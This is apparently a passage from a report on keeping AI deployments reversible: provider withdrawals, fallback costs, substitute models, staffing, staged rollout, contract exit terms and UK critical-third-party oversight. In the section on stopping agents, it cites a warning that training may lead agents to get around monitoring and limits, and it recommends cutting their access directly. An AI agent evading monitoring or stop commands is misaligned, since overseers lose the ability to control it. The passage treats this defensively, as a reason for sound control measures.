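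How well the removal itself went is less clear. The 180 days ran out around the beginning of September. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) wrote on 25 September that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. That phrase may mean the work was unfinished, or it may only describe what the law allowed.

The appeals court accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. A complete register of uses would have made that review quicker, though it might not have changed his mind. Contractors face a similar difficulty because they have to certify that they don't use Claude in defence work, and it is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that supports the work only indirectly, or Claude inside another company's software. Herbert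 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude risk both legal trouble and disruption until Anthropic wins. Some may stop using Claude altogether.

The ban is also evidence that a government won't always protect an AI company whose product it uses. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. But the Pentagon could buy models from other companies, and Anthropic was in no danger of failing. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. The government might behave differently if no other company could do the work.

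User protests can lead a provider to reverse a planned withdrawal. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Developers had access through the API throughout. OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, so the reversal doesn't show what it would do with a dangerous model. But users protested even though the replacement was more capable and already available, so a provider recalling a popular model for safety should expect at least as much resistance.

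SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. It did so because it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, not because of a fault in a model. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. It withheld future models in the meantime.

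OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept the models available. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* adds that the agreement includes stronger protections over the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Still, a deployer should check whether its own contracts have a similar clause, since it may have no say in who buys its software supplier.

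In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. This might have been the most useful case for judging how much a safety measure disrupts work, but it is unclear whether the pause interrupted customers' work or only OpenAI's own.

Routine retirements are far more common than any of these disputes. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that programs still calling GPT-5 after that date will get an error, and that fine-tuned versions stop on the same day. Customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement will pay four times as much for input text and 2.5 times as much for output text. From 1 December 2026, Google will instead redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Programs that use the older models will keep working, but their answers,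 speed and cost can change, and a deployer that missed the announcement might not notice.

GPT-5 will have been in the API for about 16 months when OpenAI retires it. A particular model version is almost certain to be withdrawn within a few years, so a 5 percent yearly chance is much too low. Routine retirements come with months of notice and a named successor, so they cost far less than $40 million. Sudden withdrawals cost more but are too rare to give a reliable yearly rate. Deployers can use routine retirements to practice for sudden withdrawals, provided they sometimes switch to a different company's model instead of the suggested successor.

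### When a society cannot go back

Each organisation might be able to replace its AI provider while society as a whole loses the ability to do without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could eventually leave people with no real influence over their future, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. A customer can buy coffee because thousands of people earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and because the customer earns a living too. If AI does nearly all the work, most people lose their wages and with them their power as consumers.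 A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to the others. For example, a government might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits to influence politics and public opinion. The resulting policies let them replace more workers. At the extreme, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy grows quickly.

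Two pressures can make an AI deployment harder to reverse. The first is competition. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that let AI decide, which discourages them from keeping people ready to take over. The second, "anticipatory disinvestment", starts before AI can do the job. If students and employers expect AI to take over translation, fewer people train as translators, and the human fallback shrinks while it is still needed. Contracting with a second AI provider doesn't reduce either pressure.

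The argument is about incentives, and so far there is little direct evidence for it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American income has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, despite major technological change. They think AI is different because it may eventually replace people in almost all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. The argument depends heavily on this difference, because people who keep enough valuable work also keep much of their bargaining power.

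A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring strikes and new governments while people still had the power to change course. It could also cut consumer spending, which is about 70 percent of the American economy, and so reduce the money available for AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that if people still receive income from investments or the state, the economy may appear to thrive, and there may be no crisis that prompts them to act until they have lost their influence.

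*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a simpler version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after the models are built, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Reversible deployment could be part of this. If a rule required every hospital in a country to keep enough staff who can work without AI, no hospital would lose out to domestic rivals for it. Competition from other countries would remain. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a credible plan for stopping the whole process.

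### The costs of staying reversible

A fallback can cost more than it is worth. If the one in the earlier example cost $2 million a year to maintain instead of $500,000, it would be worth keeping only above a probability of 5.7 percent. At 5 percent, even a deployer that bore the whole loss should do without it. An unreliable fallback is also worth less. If the $500,000 version worked only half the time, its threshold would double to about 2.9 percent. Deployers should therefore keep fallbacks mainly for their most urgent tasks, such as the benefits office's hardship claims.

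Waiting for more evidence also means giving up benefits. If the hospital group's system brought $20 million in its first year instead of $10 million, committing now would be worth $37 million and waiting only $35 million. In medicine, the benefits may include lives saved. Withdrawing a useful system gives up benefits too. Steptoe quotes an open letter from security experts, led by Alex Stamos, who complained that the suspension of Fable 5 had "taken the best models away from defenders". The loss of benefits is a good argument against long delays and hasty recalls, but not against fallbacks, which let a deployer start early.

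A more difficult objection is that some of the largest gains come only after an organisation has rebuilt its work around a technology. Factories gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more from rearranging the whole building around many small motors. A hospital that keeps its old admissions system ready to use may never get similar gains from AI. If full rebuilding raised the hospital group's later benefits in the good case from $50 million to $70 million, committing now would be worth $41 million, almost the same as the $41.5 million from reversible deployment.

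The group could do better by keeping the deployment reversible for the first year and rebuilding only if the system works well. If rebuilding costs no more a year later, this plan is worth 10 − 2 + 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 5, or $55.5 million. Waiting helps less if the problems appear only after the rebuilding. In that case, the group could rebuild one hospital first and keep the others able to take its patients. After a full rebuild, it would still need a way to provide urgent care without the AI, even if more slowly and for far fewer patients.

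Making withdrawal easy may also encourage governments to order it on poor evidence, or to punish a company they dislike. In her dissent from the Pentagon ruling, Judge Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. A threat to drop a supplier is more believable if dropping it causes little disruption. But dependence is a poor safeguard against such abuse, because it protects dangerous products as well as wronged companies. Legal limits on the power to withdraw a model would be more precise. While protesting against the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Deployers benefit from a fallback whether or not an order is justified, because either kind stops their work just as quickly.

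## Building and testing a deployment that can be switched or stopped

A deployer can prepare for losing an AI system by deciding how long it could manage without the system, keeping what a replacement would need, choosing a fallback, and practising the switch on real work. Few organisations seem to do all of this. APRA, the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that few had tested a plan for leaving or replacing a critical AI provider (APRA, 2026).

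Routine model retirements offer some evidence of how unprepared deployers cope when they lose a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82 percent of these changes came after the provider had shut the model down, and only 27 percent of the late changes came within a month of the shutdown. Nearly half of the late changes mentioned no breakage, so some of these applications may not have been in active use. A hospital would presumably do better than hobby projects on GitHub, although Kim found that popular projects were late as often as obscure ones.

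### How long the service can stop, and what must continue

Suppose a national benefits agency uses AI to decide 12,000 cases a day, of which 2,400 are urgent because the claimant has no money for food or rent. Before choosing any technology, the agency has to set the longest outage it can tolerate and the minimum service it must maintain during one. It might decide that urgent cases need an answer the same day and the others can wait two weeks.

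Stricter limits cost more. If a trained member of staff can decide 60 cases a day, the urgent cases would need 40 people and all 12,000 cases would need 200. An agency that insisted on full service during an outage would almost certainly have to pay for a second AI system. Managers should base the limits on when claimants come to harm, rather than on what the current fallback can achieve.

*The AI Resilience Gap* recommends a limit on errors as well as on downtime. The agency could mix 100 old cases with known answers into each day's work. Suppose the model usually gets four of them wrong, and the agency switches to its fallback on any day with eight or more errors. Chance alone would trigger a switch about once every three weeks. With 500 old cases a day and a threshold of 40 errors, false alarms would be very rare, and if the error rate doubled, the agency would usually notice within a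 few days. That may be too slow for urgent cases, so staff should also check some of the model's answers in those cases the same day.

### Keeping prompts, data and tests ready to move

The agency should keep its own copies of its prompts, the documents the model consults, any fine-tuning examples, the logs and the test cases. Many deployers leave some of these in the provider's account, and could lose access to them if the account is suspended or the provider goes bankrupt. A weekly automatic export is cheap. The test cases matter most during a switch, because without them nobody can tell whether the new model is good enough.

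The agency's programs should reach models through an interface, a layer of code that passes requests to the model named in a settings file. Most applications lack one. Only 6 percent of the moves Kim studied changed settings or documentation alone, and in the rest programmers had to edit the application's own code. A typical application that only sent prompts needed six new lines of code, an agent needed 63, and one built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700.

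An interface makes the switch smaller but doesn't seem to make it happen earlier. Projects that already had an interface were late 70 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those without one. Someone still has to watch for retirement notices. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and raises an alarm before the shutdown date.

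The agency can write the interface itself or rent a gateway, a service that already connects to many models. A gateway saves work but adds a supplier whose failure would cut off every model at once, so the agency would also need a direct connection to at least one provider. Both kinds of interface tend to support only features that most models share. If a feature that only one provider offers makes the AI much better, the agency could use it for cases that can wait two weeks but not for urgent ones.

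### Choosing a fallback

The table compares five fallbacks for the agency. The costs are invented, based on $1.5 million a year for the main model and $60,000 a year for each member of staff.

| Fallback | Ready in | Extra cost a year | Cases it can take | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider that already decides a tenth of cases | Minutes | $0.3 million | All, if the provider has room | Close to the main model |
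| Second provider on standby | A day or more | $0.1 million | All, if the provider has room | Close to the main model when last tested |
| Open-weight model on the agency's own machines | Minutes, if the machines are running | $1 million | As many as the machines allow | Often somewhat lower |
| Simpler software | An hour | $0.2 million | Routine cases that fixed rules can settle | Good within the rules, useless outside them |
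| Forty trained staff | The same day | $2.4 million, less the value of their other work | 2,400 a day | Good, if they stay in practice |

For most of the agency's work, a second provider running live is probably the best choice. This provider decides 1,200 real cases a day, so the agency finds out quickly if it stops working. But two claimants in the same position may get different decisions because different models handled their cases. If the law or public opinion won't accept this, a standby provider is better, but the agency has to test it regularly. Either arrangement can fail if the two providers share a data centre, or if all the other deployers switch at the same time.

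An open-weight model on the agency's own machines avoids both problems, and no provider can withdraw it. But the agency has to pay for those machines all year and employ engineers who can run them. This option makes most sense for an organisation that already has the machines and engineers, or that cannot send its data outside.

People and simpler software are slower or more limited, but they keep working when a fault affects every available model. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and discards them. Keeping the rules up to date would have left the firm with a fallback. The paper calls an AI system "irreducible" when no other model, software or manual process could take over, and assigns irreducible systems to its highest-risk tier when they are used in critical services. For urgent cases,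 the agency should have a second provider for ordinary outages and trained staff for failures that disable both providers.

### Choosing a substitute model

The capability scores described earlier for banking can help a deployer find a substitute. Hudson suggests choosing the next-highest scorer for the relevant kind of work from a different provider, as long as its score is within a set distance of the main model's. The average model scores 50, and ten points are one standard deviation, so a substitute two points behind is nearly as good on these tests and one ten points behind is much weaker. The benefits agency could use the scores for general work activities, such as processing information or checking compliance with a standard, in place of the banking scores.

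Suppose the agency's main model scores 68 and the agency will accept a loss of up to five points. These are the candidates:

| Model | Score | Company | Cloud | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 67 | Same as the main model | Same | Reject, because one company could withdraw both |
| C | 66 | Different | Same | Meets Hudson's rule, but one cloud failure stops both |
| D | 64 | Different | Different | Best choice |
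| E | 57 | Different | Different | Reject, because it is 11 points behind |

D scores two points lower than C, which is only a little more than the scores of established models typically move when Hudson updates the data. The agency therefore gives up very little by choosing D to get a separate cloud.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model with scores of 70, 70, 70 and 46 for four activities averages 64, while one that scores 63 for each averages 63. If the 46 is for checking compliance with rules, the second model is the safer choice for deciding benefits. Hudson advises checking the individual scores as well. Many of the underlying results come from the companies that made the models, and the scores don't reflect price.

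*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint tested possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku on its own work as the model neared retirement. Verint used the model in a system that handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month. The company started with 11 models that had passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Two could not reliably produce answers in the format its software needed, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Verint also counted how often each model declined to answer, because the company prefers "I don't know" to a confident mistake.

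Of the five models left, only Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model in the lowest price tier, was available in every region Verint served. Verint chose it for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for customers who needed to process files.

Verint used another AI model to mark the answers, and people checked a sample of the marking. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic marker accepted about 90 percent of the right answers but also 38 percent of the wrong ones. A deployer that trusted such a marker could badly underestimate a substitute's mistakes. Casey and colleagues used the sample checked by people to correct for this, and needed human marking only once for each set of questions.

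A substitute with a higher average score can still be worse at particular tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as "reliably regressed" if the newer model's success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower and chance was an unlikely explanation. Even where the newer model's average score rose, between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of questions had reliably regressed.

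Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so the share may be lower in routine work. But all three models came from one company, and switching to another company's model could well change more. The agency should therefore compare results for each type of case, especially urgent ones, and run each test several times. An earlier study of smaller models, which Xu and Wu cite, found that testing each question once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes.

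Some failures involve only the format of an answer. On a test of following instructions, the newest model scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor, but the drop almost vanished when the scoring ignored small differences in layout. A person reading the answers would hardly notice these differences, but a payment system that expects a date in one exact form might reject the answers. The agency should therefore test the substitute together with the software that uses its answers.

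The evidence is mixed on whether a deployer must rewrite its prompts when it switches models. Verint's old prompt worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite as several versions the company had adapted for that model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model helped all seven others, while a prompt tuned for another made five models worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to a different model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. A deployer can reasonably try its existing prompt first and write a separate one only if tests show a need.

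### How many people a manual fallback needs

Forty trained staff, each deciding 60 cases a day, can handle exactly the agency's 2,400 daily urgent cases. The other 9,600 cases each day wait, so a three-day outage leaves a backlog of 28,800. If the AI can decide 15,000 cases a day when it returns, it can work through 3,000 backlogged cases a day on top of the new ones and clear the backlog in about ten days. The agency would just about meet its two-week limit.

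Suppose that, after a year without outages, the agency cuts the forty staff to twenty and saves $1.2 million a year. Nothing changes on an ordinary day. In an outage, however, the twenty can decide only 1,200 cases a day, so half of the urgent cases go undecided, affecting 3,600 people over three days. *The AI Resilience Gap* warns that a firm whose AI assistant answers customers may be similarly tempted to cut staff at the call centre that serves as its fallback.

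Even forty is too few once the agency allows for ordinary problems. If 10 percent of the staff are ill or on holiday, 240 urgent cases a day go undecided. Cases also become urgent while they wait. If 5 percent of the waiting cases do so each day, the staff face 480 extra urgent cases on the second day and 936 on the third.

Sorting the cases could be a bigger problem. If the AI normally picks out the urgent ones, staff have to find them among 12,000 when it stops. At one minute per case, this takes 200 hours, or a full day's work for 25 of the 40 staff. The other 15 can decide only 900 urgent cases. The agency can avoid most of this sorting with simple software. For example, the form can ask claimants whether they have money for food and rent, and the software can sort cases by the answer.

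The forty also need work to do while the AI is working. Every day they could decide a share of real cases from the beginning, instead of only checking the AI's answers. This would keep them in practice and recover part of their cost.

### Widening use in stages

APRA expects company boards to define in advance what will trigger action when AI isn't working as expected. The agency, which had about 200 staff before it adopted AI, could use these stages and conditions:

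| Stage | What the AI does | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests decisions while staff decide every case | It agrees with staff about as often as they agree with each other | Not applicable |
| 2 | Decides 600 non-urgent cases a day, and staff check all of them | It has decided 6,000 with no serious error | It makes a serious error |
| 3 | Decides all 9,600 non-urgent cases, and staff check a sample | Staff have passed a rehearsal of the urgent work | The error rate in the sample doubles |
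| 4 | Decides all 12,000 cases | Not applicable | Too few trained staff remain to cover urgent cases |

A successful trial can't rule out rare serious errors. If the AI makes none in 6,000 cases, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 2,000. At 9,600 cases a day, a rate just under that limit could still produce nearly five serious errors daily, so staff have to keep checking after the trial ends. A longer trial would find rarer errors but delay the benefits.

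The agency can step back only if it still has enough people to do the work. It would need 160 staff to take back all the non-urgent cases in stage 3, so it should reduce staff more slowly than the AI takes over their work. Keeping all 160 for an extra six months would cost $4.8 million. If the agency can't justify that, it should have the second provider running before it reduces staff, so that it can step back to that provider instead.

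One named person should have the authority to switch or stop the system without first getting agreement from the provider or the managers who bought it. Otherwise, the agency may spend the first day of a serious fault seeking their agreement.

### Stopping agents partway through a task

Stopping an agent may leave a task half done in other systems, whereas stopping a chatbot loses only an unfinished answer. Reed and colleagues explain that agents can carry out transactions, make payments and recruit other AI systems to help. Suppose an agency switches off an agent that is moving a claimant to a new benefit, after it has cancelled the old payments but before it has set up the new ones. The claimant then gets nothing, and no system reports an error.

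The agency can let agents finish their current tasks and give them no new ones, or it can stop them at once. Letting them finish leaves fewer half-done actions and suits an ordinary change of provider. If an agent is doing harm, the agency has to stop it immediately, even though that leaves more to repair.

To stop an agent reliably, the agency should cut off the agent's access to its systems. Reed and colleagues warn that training may encourage agents to get around monitoring and other limits, so a stop command that relies on the agent's cooperation isn't enough. Each agent should have its own short-lived login details that open only the systems it needs. If several agents share one password, the agency can't cut off one without cutting off them all. The agency also has to cancel the access of any other AI systems the agent recruited, so it needs a record of them.

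The agency can then repair the unfinished work using a log of every action each agent took, stored where the agents can't change it. For each kind of action, programmers write a way to reverse it, such as restoring a cancelled payment. A separate program with its own access can go through the log and either complete or reverse each unfinished task. Each payment needs a unique reference number so that the replacement system can check whether it has already been sent.

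Some actions cannot be reversed, such as delivering a letter to a claimant. Agents should take these actions last, or only with a person's approval. Limiting how fast agents act also reduces the repair work. If an agent can make at most 200 payments an hour and the agency notices a fault within half an hour, staff have no more than 100 payments to check.

The replacement model also needs information about the old one's work, but a full record can pass on the old model's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model take over from another partway through linked shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. A model generally did better with a stronger model's record than with its own, and worse with a weaker model's. The pattern held even when both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks. The new model seemed to copy how the old one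 worked, for example by writing the same kind of search queries.

Summarising the record reduced this copying, which helped when the stronger model took over from the weaker one but hurt when the weaker model took over. In one pair, the stronger model completed 29.9 percent of the remaining tasks with a summary and 23.7 percent with the full record. The weaker model completed 14.7 percent with a summary and 28.6 percent with the full record.

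A deployer whose fallback is a smaller model should therefore probably give it the full record when the main model stops, and summarise the fallback's part when the main model returns. This result is provisional because Choi and colleagues tested only four models on artificial tasks. If the deployer is switching because the main model has a dangerous flaw, a summary may be better despite its lower success rate, since the full record could pass the flawed behaviour to the replacement.

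### Exit terms in contracts

APRA found that contracts with AI suppliers often lacked terms on audits, model changes, incidents and data handling. MinterEllison's *APRA's AI letter* (2026), a law firm's summary of that review, recommends including these along with terms on ending the contract and moving to another supplier. For the agency, the most useful terms would be:

- The provider gives notice before it retires or changes a model, and sends it to a shared address that several people read.
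- The provider returns the agency's data, logs and fine-tuning examples in a usable format within a fixed number of days, and then deletes its copies.
- The provider names its subcontractors, including the data centres it uses, and gives notice before it changes them.
- The provider reports incidents within hours and explains the cause.
- The provider keeps the service running at the same price for a set period after either side ends the contract.

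Deployers are much less likely to move late when they get longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the models it retired, and Kim found that 89 percent of moves away from them were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13 percent of moves were late. Notice may not explain the whole gap, since leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have forced developers to plan. But 60 days is plainly too short for some deployers. The bank described earlier needed ten weeks to approve and test a replacement, so it would miss a 60-day deadline even if it started on the first day.

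According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring models in general release, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. For preview versions, OpenAI and Google may give as little as two weeks, so a deployer shouldn't use them for anything urgent. Notices also don't always reach developers. Some in Kim's study learned of a retirement only when their application returned an error, and an email to the account's owner doesn't help if the owner was a contractor who has since left.

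A small deployer with little bargaining power can still compare providers' standard terms before choosing, or join other deployers to negotiate. Even a good contract has limits because, as Reed and colleagues point out, customers may not know what information to ask for.

### Rehearsing the switch on live work

Rehearsing on a test system is safe, but it misses many of the things that go wrong, such as expired passwords, missing permissions and unusual cases. Rehearsing on live work catches more of them but carries some risk for claimants. The agency can start with non-urgent cases on a quiet day, then include some urgent ones, and eventually run the whole urgent workload without the AI for a day. It should warn staff the first few times. Later, an unannounced rehearsal would show whether the switch depends on one particular engineer being at work.

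The agency should record how long it took to notice the simulated failure, to decide to switch, and to reach the minimum service. It should also record how many cases the fallback decided per hour and how many it got wrong, compared with the main model on similar cases. Someone has to check those decisions afterwards, because otherwise a fallback that is fast but makes many errors could look like a success.

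Suppose the agency sends a tenth of one day's urgent cases, 240 of them, to four staff chosen at random. They decide only 180, or 45 each instead of 60. At that rate, the forty staff would decide 1,800 urgent cases a day in a real outage and leave 600 undecided. To decide them all, the agency would need 54 people, or more practice for the people it has. Four people on one day are a small sample, so the agency should repeat the rehearsal before hiring anyone.

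The agency should also rehearse switching back to the AI, including how to work through the backlog and avoid deciding the same case twice. It should repeat the whole exercise whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the staff.

Having switched once doesn't guarantee that the next switch will go better. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through two or more retirements. They were late for 73 percent of first retirements and 73 percent of later ones, though the late fixes came sooner in later retirements. A rehearsal therefore does little good unless someone is responsible for fixing the problems it reveals and has a deadline for doing so.

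### How fallbacks fail, and the early signs

A fallback can seem sound as planned and still fail in use. The table lists common problems and how a deployer can notice them before an outage.

| Problem | Early sign | What happens in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the fallback | No record of a date, a time taken or an error rate | The switch takes days because of missing passwords and permissions |
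| The substitute behaves differently | Similar average scores, but worse results for some types of case | Other software rejects its answers, or certain claimants get wrong decisions |
| The backup runs on the same cloud | The supplier register has the same data centre, or "unknown", for both | Both stop within minutes |
| Nobody pays for the exit plan | No budget, no named staff and no time set aside for practice | The people in the plan have left or are busy with other work |
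| Software hides the failure | Error counts stay at zero while the answers become oddly uniform | The service appears to work while giving useless answers |

Programmers often try to help users by writing code that catches errors and shows something more pleasant, but this code can hide failures. It did so in about 8 percent of the genuine moves that Kim's coders checked. One application for identifying dog breeds labelled every dog a Golden Retriever after its model was no longer available. The agency's software should raise an alarm whenever a model fails to answer, even if it also shows the claimant a polite message.

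The unfunded exit plan is probably the hardest problem to prevent, because every year without an incident makes the plan look like a waste of money. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". An auditor can quickly check whether a fallback is resourced by asking for the names of the staff who would take over tomorrow, the date each last did the work without AI, and the budget that pays for their time. If the agency can't answer, it should treat the fallback as missing and return the urgent cases to an earlier stage of the rollout while it still has people who can decide them.

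## Supervising providers that critical sectors rely on

A deployer can prepare its own fallback, but it can't inspect a provider's data centres or order the provider to fix a weakness. A government can give regulators those powers. Britain and the European Union have done so for finance, where they designate some suppliers as critical third parties and oversee them directly because many financial firms rely on them. This oversight can make a provider less likely to fail and helps regulators learn what would stop working if it did, but it does less to make the provider replaceable. It also barely covers AI models. After a second round of designations in November 2026, the British list had nine suppliers, none of them a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

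### Why Britain began overseeing suppliers

British regulators used to influence suppliers mainly through the banks that hired them. A regulator worried about a cloud company had to ask each bank to raise the matter, and most banks were too small as customers to insist on anything. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies could increase such threats unless regulators oversaw those companies directly. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) argued that when many firms rely on the same supplier, its failure could threaten the whole system.

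Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which added a chapter to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulators published their detailed rules in November 2024, and the Treasury made the first designations in July 2026, five years after the committee's conclusion. Cloud companies changed little in those five years. A similar delay would matter more for AI, where models are replaced quickly. OpenAI, for example, is retiring GPT-5 after about 16 months.

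### The designation test

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. These factors roughly match criticality and concentration. The Treasury may also consider substitutability, though it doesn't have to. It should, because a supplier used by a hundred banks would probably not threaten financial stability if they could replace it within an hour.

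The word "confidence" broadens the test. If an AI assistant used by several banks gave customers false account balances, the banks might lose little money directly, but frightened customers could start withdrawing their savings.

HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. The regulators recommend a supplier. They are the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the FCA. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
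2. The Treasury consults the regulators and gives the supplier a period, usually three months, to respond in writing.
3. The Treasury decides, generally within another three months, and tells the supplier which of its services it considers material.
4. The Treasury makes the designation by regulations, which Parliament does not debate.
5. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend removing a supplier.

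The Treasury designates companies rather than particular models, and banks don't change supplier whenever a new model tops the rankings. A six-month delay is therefore less of a problem than it seems, even though the lead among AI models can change three or four times in that period. The bigger delay comes before the first step, because regulators have to notice that a developer has become important, and their main survey of AI in finance takes place every two years.

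### What a designated supplier has to do

The regulators' rules apply only to the supplier's services that matter to the financial system. For each of these services, the supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind it, and test whether it could continue through a severe but plausible disruption. The supplier must report serious incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms, and send the regulators regular self-assessments. It must also plan for the end of the service, including how customers will get their data back.

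These duties would suit an AI developer in some respects. After the outages of September 2026, Anthropic did not say publicly which supplier had caused Claude's "infrastructure issue". A designated developer would have had to map its rented data centres in advance and explain a serious failure to the regulators, even if the explanation stayed confidential.

The incident-reporting rules fit less well when a model keeps running but its answers get worse, because regulators wrote them mainly for interrupted services and lost or damaged data. If a developer updated its model and the new version misjudged a tenth of loan applications, the developer might not consider this an incident it had to report. Regulators could specify how large a fall in accuracy must be reported, which would require agreed tests for each important use.

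### Powers, and a sanction regulators may be unable to use

Under the 2000 Act, regulators can demand documents from a designated supplier, commission a report from an outside expert, investigate suspected breaches and obtain a warrant to enter premises. They can also direct the supplier to do or stop doing something, immediately if necessary, though the supplier can appeal to a tribunal.

If a direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a supplier that follows it in good faith is generally immune from claims for damages. For example, if regulators ordered a developer to withdraw a faulty model from banks, the banks could not sue the developer for the interruption, so it would have one less reason to resist.

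When a supplier breaks the rules, regulators can publish a criticism of it, or ban or restrict its services to financial firms. The chapter doesn't provide for fines. Regulators may impose a ban only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. But the Treasury designates a supplier because losing its services could do that, so a complete ban is almost impossible for as long as the supplier meets the test for designation.

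Regulators still have narrower options. They could forbid new contracts while leaving existing ones alone, or restrict one service for one type of firm. A ban on new contracts doesn't interrupt existing services, and dependence on the supplier shrinks as old contracts end, so a complete ban might become safe after a few years. This gradual approach only works against slow problems such as persistent poor management. If the supplier's model turned out to be an immediate danger, regulators would need their power of direction, and banks would need fallbacks.

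### What stays with the client firm

Financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for disruption, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, a guide from the trade site Compare the Cloud, likewise warns financial technology companies that they cannot present the oversight regime for critical third parties as their own compliance.

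This rule makes economic sense because effective supervision can make a fallback cost a deployer more than it saves. In the earlier example, a fallback costing $500,000 a year reduced a deployer's cost of losing its AI system from $40 million to $5 million. Suppose supervision cuts the annual chance of losing the system from 5 percent to 1 percent. The deployer's average annual cost is then $550,000 with the fallback and $400,000 without it, so the deployer drops the fallback.

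On average the deployer is better off than before, when it was spending $750,000. But if 300 deployers make the same choice and the provider fails anyway, together they lose $12 billion instead of $1.5 billion, and a government facing the larger loss will be more tempted to step in. Supervision can therefore make failures rarer but also make the provider harder to let fail, unless regulators also check that clients keep their fallbacks.

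From 2027, regulated firms must report in more detail on the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Regulators could combine these reports across the sector to see which suppliers matter most and how many firms have a tested way to leave them.

### The first nine designations

The table lists the designated companies, which are named in HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* and Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The last column gives each company's best-known service to finance, but the regulators may oversee other services too.

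| Round | Company | Service |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing |
| July 2026 | Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing |
| July 2026 | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing and office software |
| July 2026 | Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Databases and cloud computing |
| November 2026 | BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments |
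| November 2026 | Bloomberg L.P. | Market data |
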